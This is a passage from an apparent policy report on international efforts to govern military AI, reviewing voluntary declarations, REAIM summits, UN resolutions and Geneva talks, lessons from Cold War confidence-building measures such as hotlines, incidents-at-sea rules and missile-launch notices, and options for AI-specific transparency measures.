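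Commanders would reasonably ask to exempt moving targets, such as a launcher about to fire, from a minimum review time, and an army could stretch that exemption to cover most strikes. A minimum review time also cannot ensure that reviewers are attentive, but it would at least leave evidence if the army also had to record each recommendation and its review. A court or an official inquiry could inspect those records, though other governments could not do so routinely.

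No international text contains rules this specific. Those that exist are voluntary, and most of their language is general.

### The dormant Political Declaration

In February 2023 Washington issued a political declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomy responsibly, and it published the current version that November. More than 50 states endorsed it, many of them American allies. China and Russia did not. It applies to decision support as well as weapons, and its endorsers accepted that:

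- senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences;
- people who use AI, or approve its use, should have training in its limits and in the risk of automation bias;
- each system should have a well-defined purpose, and testers should check it against that purpose throughout its life;
- defence staff should be able to audit how developers built a system, and operators should be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly.

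These standards are sensible, but they say only what states "should" do, and endorsers don't have to report on what they have done. In 2024 endorsers met in Maryland and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, which might have turned the principles into shared practice. The United States has since suspended the effort despite considerable support among like-minded states, according to *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Another endorser could convene the group, but it would lack what made the declaration unusual, a promise by the leading military user of AI to follow standards it had written.

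### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons, and to bring companies, researchers and campaigners together with governments. The organisers have not invited Russia since its invasion of Ukraine.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short Call to Action. About 60 also endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. The United States was among them, but China and roughly 30 other governments at the summit did not endorse it, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. The Seoul text covered more, including what kinds of risk assessment to make and the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called it an incremental step and warned that going "too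 fast, too soon" would drive many countries away.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the states present signed its Pathways to Action. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts attendance at 80 states, while Tiền Phong's *Mỹ, Trung Quốc không ký tuyên bố chung*, a Vietnamese report relaying Reuters, puts it at 85. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

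The document they declined is the most detailed of the three. Its signatories agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". REAIM (2026) adds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the setting, the task, the system's abilities, and the training and fatigue of the staff. The mention of fatigue comes closer to the problem of an officer with hundreds of flags to review than the diplomats' phrases on human control do, but the document sets no limit on workload. The signatories also supported audit trails, incident reporting, testing for defined uses, and a period of training on each system before operational use. The document only invites states, companies and others to do all of this. Unlike the Seoul text, it contains nothing on nuclear weapons.

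Support for the UN resolutions rose over the same period that the number of signatories fell from 60 to 35, so the fall does not show a collapse of interest. A longer text gives governments more to object to, but Washington's change of position probably mattered more, both for its own signature and for those of states that follow its lead. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments were weighing principles of responsible use against the need to develop the technology and stay competitive. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

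### Two General Assembly resolutions and an American reversal

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to HCSS. Russia and North Korea were the only opponents in the earlier committee vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution requested the Secretary-General's report and encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI.

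The second resolution, 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva and required the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to write a factual summary for the next session of the First Committee. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* had presented the talks as a way to give governments a "shared baseline" for later work.

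The United States voted for the 2024 text but opposed the new one. Its delegates said the new text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Three days of informal talks fall far short of central control, so the objection makes more sense as a judgement about what might follow. The sponsors openly hoped that the talks would lead to something larger.

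| Text | Support | What its supporters agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Apply voluntary standards of oversight, training and testing to their own forces |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60, with the United States and China | Recognise the risks and keep discussing responsible use |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60, with the United States but not China | Assess risks and keep human control, including over nuclear use |
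| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions | Give the Secretary-General their views |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Meet for three days in Geneva |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35, without the United States or China | Work towards audit trails, defined uses, training and incident reporting |
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | 171 in favour | Hold a structured dialogue |

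The three UN texts won support from far more states than the others, but they commit states mainly to discussion, so a government can vote for them without changing its own military practices.

### Three days in Geneva

Governments from every region attended the informal exchanges on 15–17 June 2026, which were also open to the Red Cross, academics, companies and campaign groups. The United States did not attend. Israel and most of the large technology companies that sell to armed forces took no active part, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. So the states with the most recent experience of AI-assisted targeting, apart from Ukraine and Russia, were largely missing from a discussion of its effects.

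The programme's thirteen sessions covered subjects from definitions to nuclear, cyber, chemical and biological risks, with one hour for proposed rules. Many participants warned of civilian deaths and unintended escalation but reached no consensus on what to do about them. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to work out what the Assembly should do next.

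### A working group or the Disarmament Commission

Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and many preferred an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join. The General Assembly creates such groups and writes their mandates. Several states wanted a narrow mandate, for example on confidence-building measures or on how to design systems responsibly, because a group on military AI in general could talk for years without finishing anything.

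Russia instead suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which also includes every UN member. The commission meets for about three weeks a year to agree recommendations by consensus. Russia argued that the commission's membership and experience suited it to writing practical guidelines. But since 1999 the commission has agreed on substantive recommendations only in 2017 and 2023, and in 2026 it could not hold a formal session because the United States objected to an agenda item on emerging technologies. Vestner and Cleobury call the Russian proposal perhaps mischievous, since Russia knew that the United States would probably oppose it.

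The choice depends mostly on whether a single state should be able to block decisions. Unlike the commission, a working group can decide by vote if its mandate allows, so a majority could adopt recommendations over Russian or American objections. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that the sponsors might attract both countries by offering a group that decides by consensus.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the group's purpose. Consensus would do little harm if the group aims to exchange information or agree on a common vocabulary, since neither is of much use without the main military powers. If it aims to set a standard for reviewing targets, the veto would probably lead to wording that each army thinks it already meets, as happened with some of the clauses on autonomous weapons. In that case, a text that 150 states adopted by vote might be more useful, even though the armies that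 use the most AI would not feel bound by it.

The timing made the decision harder because the First Committee had to act in October, before the November review conference settled the future of the expert group on autonomous weapons. Many states wanted to know that outcome before starting another process, and small delegations already struggle to follow UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. A "structured dialogue" suits these cautious states because the term implies neither negotiations nor recommendations. The expert group now has until 2028, so the two discussions will run in parallel.

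### What the large powers and the sponsors want

American officials have opposed a UN role in governing civilian as well as military AI. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the US representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that governments should not shift responsibility for AI to international organisations. The United States has been less hostile to REAIM, and it helped pay for UNIDIR's new research centre on military AI. The current administration is very unlikely to join a UN process, so the sponsors of such a process have to decide whether to design one that a later administration could join.

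Russia voted against both earlier resolutions but brought a working paper to Geneva. It would accept a dialogue that works by consensus and includes all the major powers, and it called REAIM a "destructive" attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. It is more willing to use majority votes on civilian AI. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved Russia's own resolution on AI, which expressly excludes military uses, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions.

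China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said some major powers were trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. But China signed neither the Seoul nor the A Coruña text, both of which placed more demands on national armed forces. Vestner and Cleobury expect Beijing to be cautious about anything that would constrain its current military advantages.

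The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the UN resolutions and also lead the REAIM summits. Critics could see a conflict between promoting a universal process and leading one that excludes Russia. The sponsors would probably answer that the summits bring in companies and test ideas, while the UN supplies legitimacy. The A Coruña result weakens that answer somewhat, since fewer than a fifth of UN members back the summit's latest ideas.

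### African and Latin American states

Governments in Africa and Latin America have been most active on related issues. Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty on autonomous weapons at a meeting in Costa Rica in 2023, and West African states did the same in Sierra Leone in 2024. Mexico led the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Neither region votes as a bloc on military AI in general. Most of their governments supported resolution 80/58, but Burundi voted against it, and Argentina and Nicaragua abstained.

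Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that governments agree AI is risky but disagree sharply about why, with developed and developing countries particularly divided. In military matters, one reason is that some states cannot build military AI systems themselves. Such a state may worry less about losing an arms race than about depending on a foreign supplier, or facing a neighbour or armed group that has bought better software. Testing rules are also of little use to a ministry without engineers to run the tests.

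The A Coruña text therefore includes regional training centres, directories of contacts and technical cooperation, and the capacity gap was also discussed in Geneva. None of these texts has a budget or a timetable. Kenya's summit could change the emphasis, and Vestner and Cleobury think it would help most by giving countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. Sub-Saharan governments, which were absent from the Secretary-General's 2025 report, would also have a summit on their own continent.

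### The case from human rights

The campaign groups mainly object that delegates at the Geneva exchanges discussed almost only humanitarian law. That law governs attacks, but it regulates much less of what happens in the years before, when a state gathers the phone records, facial images and movement data that software later uses to propose targets. Joris and colleagues argue that human rights law applies at that stage, so the collection needs a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. If a state may not lawfully monitor a whole population, it should not have the data to rank those people for attack.

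The argument is strongest for surveillance in peacetime or inside a state's own territory. It is more contested abroad, because the United States and Israel, among others, dispute that human rights treaties bind them outside their borders.

Joris and colleagues also want states to build on the rules they have already accepted for civilian AI, such as the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. This would save time because those texts already set out duties on transparency and oversight. But governments deliberately excluded military uses from them. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, the Council of Europe treaty leaves out national defence, and the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, which the groups also cite, is limited to the non-military domain. Diplomats can copy the content of these rules, but they cannot claim that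 states have agreed to apply them to war.

### Limits set by companies

Companies received little attention in Geneva, although they build the models, run the cloud services and update the software. Some have set their own limits. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was a harder test. Anthropic would not let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about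 citizens. Pentagon officials replied that the armed forces already obey the law and that a supplier should not decide how they operate. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said included similar protections.

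Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered decision support. Claude was still part of Maven when the campaign against Iran began the day after the deadline, and helping officers find targets that a person would then approve broke neither limit. Even a company willing to lose its largest government customer had, like the diplomats in Geneva, left decision support unrestricted.

The Pentagon's argument has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army needs to know that its software will work in a war. Foreign buyers have the same worry and less influence over the supplier. The argument is weaker where laws are missing, because "any lawful use" permits anything not yet regulated. A supplier may also know better than its customer when a model is unreliable.

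UNIDIR hopes to give companies a common starting point. In June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In October it announced that the centre would include a forum for governments, companies and researchers, though its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press story (Lederer, 2026), reports that UNIDIR is also drafting a "framework for responsible industry behavior", which will include practical guidelines based on international law and human rights, and that it planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

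A shared standard could reduce the business a company loses by refusing a use, because a customer that rejected its terms would meet similar terms elsewhere. This would work only if the other companies an army could turn to, including Chinese ones, also adopted the standard. The guidelines will be voluntary, so a government that wanted its suppliers to follow them would have to write them into its contracts.

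## What have confidence-building measures achieved in other fields?

Governments that disagree about rules for military AI could still make their conduct easier for rivals to understand. Rivals have done this in other fields since the 1960s, with mixed results. The United States and Russia still warn each other before they test long-range missiles, despite the war in Ukraine. But Europe's system for announcing troop movements did not stop Russia from massing an invasion force in early 2022.

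### How a measure works between states that distrust each other

Suppose an army repeatedly gathers large forces near a border, nearly always to train. The neighbour sees the tanks on satellite images but can't tell whether they are there to train or to attack. If one gathering in 1,000 is the start of an attack, the neighbour learns very little from seeing one.

Now suppose the army announces 95% of its exercises weeks ahead and never announces an attack. The neighbour can largely ignore about 949 of the 1,000 gatherings. The other 51 include the one attack, and they are few enough for the neighbour to look into each one. An unannounced gathering is now about 20 times as likely to be an attack as any gathering was before. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this benefit predictability, because states that have agreed on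 a routine can detect behaviour that doesn't fit it.

Many measures also let a state ask about a neighbour's military activity before it mobilises its own troops. A refusal to answer is informative. The neighbour may also lie, but if it has to name the units, the place and the end date, the state that asked can compare the answer with its own satellite images.

Confidence-building measures can work between states that don't trust each other, as long as they share a wish to avoid a war by mistake. A government that wants a war can disguise its preparations as a routine exercise, as Egypt did before attacking Israel in 1973. Some agreements therefore add observers, inspections or limits on the size of exercises. Puscas notes that states have accepted limits less often in worldwide agreements than in bilateral or regional ones. Most measures are voluntary, but states that abruptly dropped long-standing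 practices have faced stern political reactions.

Evidence of what confidence-building measures have achieved comes mostly from incident counts and from records of what governments did in crises and whether rivals kept a measure going when relations were at their worst, because nobody can count the wars that a measure prevented.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to encode, deliver and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which carried written text over a telegraph cable and a radio circuit. They later added satellite transmission.

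The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, since Soviet commanders could have read the flights as American intervention in the war. This is good evidence that the hotline delivered useful information in time, but it does not show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have responded with force. In 1973 the hotline did not keep the United States from raising its nuclear alert level when it thought Moscow might send troops to Egypt.

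*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of missile-launch notices, lists 16 other hotlines that states have set up since. But states do not always use their hotlines. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. The two armies had had a hotline for decades, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

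### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea

In the 1960s Soviet and American warships bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two rounds of talks and signed it in May 1972.

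*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the terms of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Ships that shadow the other side must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, shine lights at the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Commanders use agreed signals, and each side warns mariners and pilots of dangerous activities in advance. The navies report incidents directly to each other and meet every year to review them.

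Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. This is the best number available for any of these measures, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and improved relations between the two countries in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall. The 1973 war was a harder test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships sailed to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but no serious incident occurred between them.

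The yearly review helped the Incidents at Sea agreement survive later quarrels. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social programme, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

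In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet officers had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. These changes are stronger evidence than the incident count because they link specific conduct to the meetings. However, Lehman was describing his own navy's diplomacy.

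The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement covers only international waters and airspace. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement's rules on signals and safe distances could not settle that dispute, because the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there. They agreed on a common interpretation of the law the next year.

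The U.S. and Russian navies still met to review the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in July 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*, 2019). Alberque and colleagues describe the agreement as still active in 2026. But it has not ended dangerous encounters. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

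### Advance notice of missile launches

A missile test can look like a nuclear attack to an early-warning satellite. Since 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have had to notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They send the notices through permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow, which they agreed to set up in 1987.

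Under the agreement reproduced in FAS's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land, and it stays valid for four days. A notice for a submarine launch need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so it does not reveal where the submarine is. The state that sends the notice decides how large an impact area to declare. A warning officer who sees a launch from the announced area on the announced day has good reason to treat it as a test.

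Neither government has reported a breakdown since 1988, although most compliance details are confidential. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. It also notified Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. There is no count of the alarms these notices prevented, so the case for them rests on their long record of use and on how they work.

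In a 1995 near miss, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches did not cover Norway. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

After that scare, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their warning systems around the clock. They also agreed to give notice of many more kinds of launch. Neither plan took effect. The governments disagreed over funding, liability and taxes, and above all over American missile defences, which Russia wanted to limit. More than 140 states have joined a voluntary code, opened in 2002, that also provides for launch notices. China, North Korea and Pakistan remain outside it, and Russia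 suspended its notices in 2008.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed. The agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial exception. Since 2005 it has required each to give the other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but each complains that the other has failed to announce some launches. The agreement also does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India accidentally launched in 2022.

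### The Vienna Document

Europe's system of advance notice of military exercises began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the Cold War rivals, agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, required 42 days' notice and allowed inspections on the ground. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, built on both agreements and applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

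Its main provisions form a ladder:

- Every year, states exchange data on their armed forces, military budgets and defence plans.
- They announce activities involving at least 9,000 troops and let others observe those involving at least 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).
- They limit the number of very large exercises, such as those with more than 40,000 troops.
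- If one state sees unusual military activity, it can demand an explanation within 48 hours and then call a meeting of all members.

States could get around the Vienna Document's rules on military exercises. It requires 42 days' notice of large exercises, but not of those that commanders call without warning their own troops, and Russia held many of these after 2013. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to admit observers. Several NATO governments believed the real figure was several times higher.

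Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity in 2014, 2021 and 2022. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that OSCE personnel could not enter Crimea in 2014. In 2021 Russia refused to explain its build-up near Ukraine, though it accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions. Early in 2022 it stopped hosting inspections, citing COVID-19.

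On 11 February 2022 Ukraine again asked Russia about its military activity. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the country was "not conducting any significant military activity" that required notice, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Russia refused to attend the meeting that followed on 18 February, six days before it invaded. At the meeting, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had massed between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January (Carpenter 2022, *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting*).

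Belarus, by contrast, agreed to talk when the Baltic states asked about its joint exercise with Russia that month, and Lithuania thanked it for doing so, according to the OSCE (2022). But troops from that exercise joined the invasion, so a willingness to talk did not prove peaceful intentions.

The procedure could not stop a government that had decided to attack, but it forced Russia to either explain the troops or refuse to. Russia refused, which was the kind of departure from routine that such measures are meant to expose. The refusal added only a little to what satellites and American intelligence had already shown, and some European governments doubted until the last days that Russia would invade.

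European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that on 16 January 2023 Russia told the OSCE it would not take part in the annual data exchange. Russia's stated reasons were that the Czech Republic had suspended its duties towards Russia and that Ukraine was withholding its own data. A Russian diplomat later told TASS, the state news agency, that Ukraine's forces might use the information. The worry is understandable in wartime, but Russia started the war and had stopped inspections before doing so.

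Russia has not formally left the Vienna Document, but the exchange of military data under it continues without Russia, whose army most worries neighbouring states. By February 2023, 50 states had delivered their data on time and four more had done so late. Europe has also lost the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and artillery, and both the United States and Russia have left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights.

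### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a presidential hotline, a defence telephone link, regular naval talks and two sets of rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but they have often failed to use these when needed. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would speak to them.

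China cut off defence contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Senior contacts resumed only after the two presidents met that November. Alberque and colleagues attribute some of the failed calls to the Communist Party's control over direct communication with the United States, which prevents officers from answering on their own authority.

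China also has a reason not to want safer encounters. It objects to American warships and aircraft operating near its coast, and fears that reducing the risk of accidents would encourage more patrols. That risk may help keep the Americans away. A 2025 Chinese policy paper called for lower nuclear risks and accused other countries of "inciting confrontation and creating crises". Washington and Moscow also disliked each other's patrols, but both had fleets around the world and wanted freedom to sail.

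For years, American officials themselves rejected the idea of an agreement with China modelled on the 1972 one with the Soviet Union. Pedrozo, who had advised on naval talks with China, argued that it would treat China's navy as an equal and would not cover the civilian agencies behind most of the harassment. The first objection is out of date, because China has since built a large ocean-going navy, but the second has held up better. When the Americans proposed similar rules in 2012, China replied that such rules implied a hostile relationship. The two countries instead joined a 2014 code for naval encounters in the Pacific, which China does not apply to its coast guard. An unnamed US Navy official quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* expected the code to do little to reduce the risk of a collision, because it would not stop anyone intent on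 causing trouble.

There have been smaller successes. China made its first call on the defence link in 2019. In September 2024, before its first intercontinental missile test over the Pacific since 1980, it reportedly notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand, though it has no formal duty to do so again.

### Cyber measures and the UN directory

Building confidence is harder with cyber operations because governments carry them out in secret. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary measures. Under these measures, they share information about their cyber strategies, name contact points and report weaknesses in software. They also exchange lists of national definitions, since two governments may mean different things by the same term.

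UN members later agreed on a worldwide directory of contact points, which opened in 2024. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert for others to contact after an attack, and states can practise in simulated incidents. The directory was on the agenda when the UN's new permanent body on cyber security held its first full meeting in July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026).

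There is little public evidence that these measures have prevented an escalation. A directory costs almost nothing and can help a small state that would otherwise not know whom to call. But a government that receives a call about an attack can deny any part in it, and the caller often can't prove otherwise. At the July meeting, several delegations complained that states use criminals and activist hackers as proxies so they can deny involvement. Miotto expects rivals to keep exchanging information on doctrine and organisation, which reveals little about their hackers' abilities, but not to let each other observe cyber exercises.

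### What the lasting measures share

The confidence-building measures that rivals kept through their worst disputes share four features. Each side can observe the other's activity directly, both want to avoid the same accident, compliance reveals little sensitive information, and professionals handle the routine work.

| Measure | Can the other side see the activity? | Do both sides want to avoid the same outcome? | What does compliance cost? | Who handles it? |
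|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes, from the ship's bridge | Yes, collisions and accidental combat | Less freedom to harass | Naval officers |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Yes, by satellite and radar | Yes, a false nuclear alarm | A date and two rough areas | Staff at permanent centres |
| Vienna Document | Mostly, by satellite and inspection | Not once Russia planned an invasion | Detailed data on forces | Diplomats and inspectors |
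| US–China encounter rules | Yes | Only partly, since danger may deter patrols | For China, safer American patrols nearby | Officers who need political approval |
| UN cyber directory | Rarely | Partly | Almost nothing | Diplomats and technical staff |

These features may also explain why the lasting measures changed so little. Rivals can easily keep a promise that requires almost nothing of them, and neither the naval rules nor the launch notices limited how many ships or missiles anyone could build. The naval rules did restrain behaviour, as the changes Lehman described show. The launch notices restrain nothing, but they are still useful because they are meant to keep a permitted test from causing a false alarm.

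The terms for ending these agreements have probably also helped them last. The 1988 agreement has no expiry date and requires 12 months' notice to leave. The naval agreement renews itself every three years unless one side objects. No leader has therefore had to defend signing a renewal when relations were poor. New START, by contrast, had a fixed end date and expired in February 2026, while the 1988 agreement on launch notices stayed in force.

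## Which confidence-building measures would suit military AI?

The confidence-building measures that rivals kept through their worst disputes covered actions each side could observe, such as a warship's course or a missile launch. Rivals can't observe each other's software in the same way, so the more promising proposals for military AI cover visible behavior instead, such as how an uncrewed boat moves or how quickly a navy explains a collision.

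### Why outsiders can't check the software

An army can copy a targeting program onto a thousand computers without building anything a satellite could see. Outsiders also can't observe an autonomous craft's programming, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in a 2021 CNAS report, so two drones that look identical may follow quite different rules.

Inspections would have limited value. A state could register a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of the software on a boat, for example, with the registered one without reading the program. A match would show that nobody had changed the software, but not what it does. Every security patch would also produce a new fingerprint, and inspectors would have to take the owner's word for what had changed.

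Observers who watch the system at work can also miss rare errors. Suppose a boat's software makes a dangerous error in one run out of 1,000. A visitor who watched 100 runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the visitor would need to watch about 3,000 runs, and start again after each update. Miotto adds that researchers are still unsure which methods can show that a military AI system behaves as its designers intended.

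States also have good reasons to refuse inspection. Miotto expects states with advanced systems to hide the limits and biases of their software, because admitting them would expose a military weakness. For example, an enemy who learned which camouflage defeats a model could repaint its vehicles within days.

Romansky (2025) notes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that private firms lead AI development and often sell the same product to civilian and military customers. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how advanced a state's AI is, and a ministry that rents a model may be unable to explain it to a rival even if it wants to.

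In a 2023 workshop paper, Shoker and colleagues looked at what developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could do. The workshop's suggestions included system cards and watermarks. A system card describes what a model can do and where it fails. Companies already publish these cards for civilian models, some of which end up in military systems, but Miotto thinks rival armies are unlikely to do the same for their own models. A watermark marks an image or text as AI-generated. It would help little against a fake video of an attack, since whoever made the fake would leave the watermark out. Ministries might gain more from digitally signing their genuine messages and footage.

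In 2013, government experts on space security distinguished measures about capabilities from measures about behaviour. Their test for any measure was to ask who must do what, when and how, and who will be able to confirm it. Puscas, in a 2024 study for UNIDIR, suggests that both the distinction and the test can inform work on AI. Measures about behaviour pass this test more easily, because a neighbouring state can see how an uncrewed craft behaves even though its code is hidden.

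### Publishing plans and test methods

The least demanding step is for states to publish their policies on military AI. Miotto suggests that they voluntarily add information about their military AI spending and research, the weapons that use AI, and any new doctrine to the data they exchange under the Vienna Document. He argues that if a neighbour stations drones with autonomous navigation along the border, a government may care more about why they are there than about whether the software works.

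A rival would probably learn more from published doctrine than from budgets, because AI spending is spread across many software contracts and two ministries would rarely count it the same way. Other governments can compare a published rule on who may approve a strike with a state's later conduct. Horowitz and Scharre warn that principles that clash with a state's actions can damage both its credibility and the norm. The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, including that its systems be reliable and traceable. A foreign reader would now weigh those principles against the strike on the school in Minab.

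Governments also need shared definitions. UNIDIR's new forum is working on an "AI security lexicon" to clarify terms such as autonomy and safety, dpa-AFX reports.

Sharing test methods would reduce a different risk, that armies rush unreliable systems into service because they think rivals are doing so. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states describe their testing procedures without disclosing results, much as the United States encourages legal reviews of weapons but keeps its own reviews private. Their main reservation is that the measure might help a rival learn to test properly and so field more effective weapons.

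States can limit that drawback by choosing which methods to share. Navies could exchange their tests of how a boat avoids collisions or what it does when it loses its radio link, and keep their tests of target recognition to themselves. Helping a rival avoid collisions makes peacetime encounters safer and adds fairly little to its strength in war. Joint civilian research on AI safety also has few drawbacks, and Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975.

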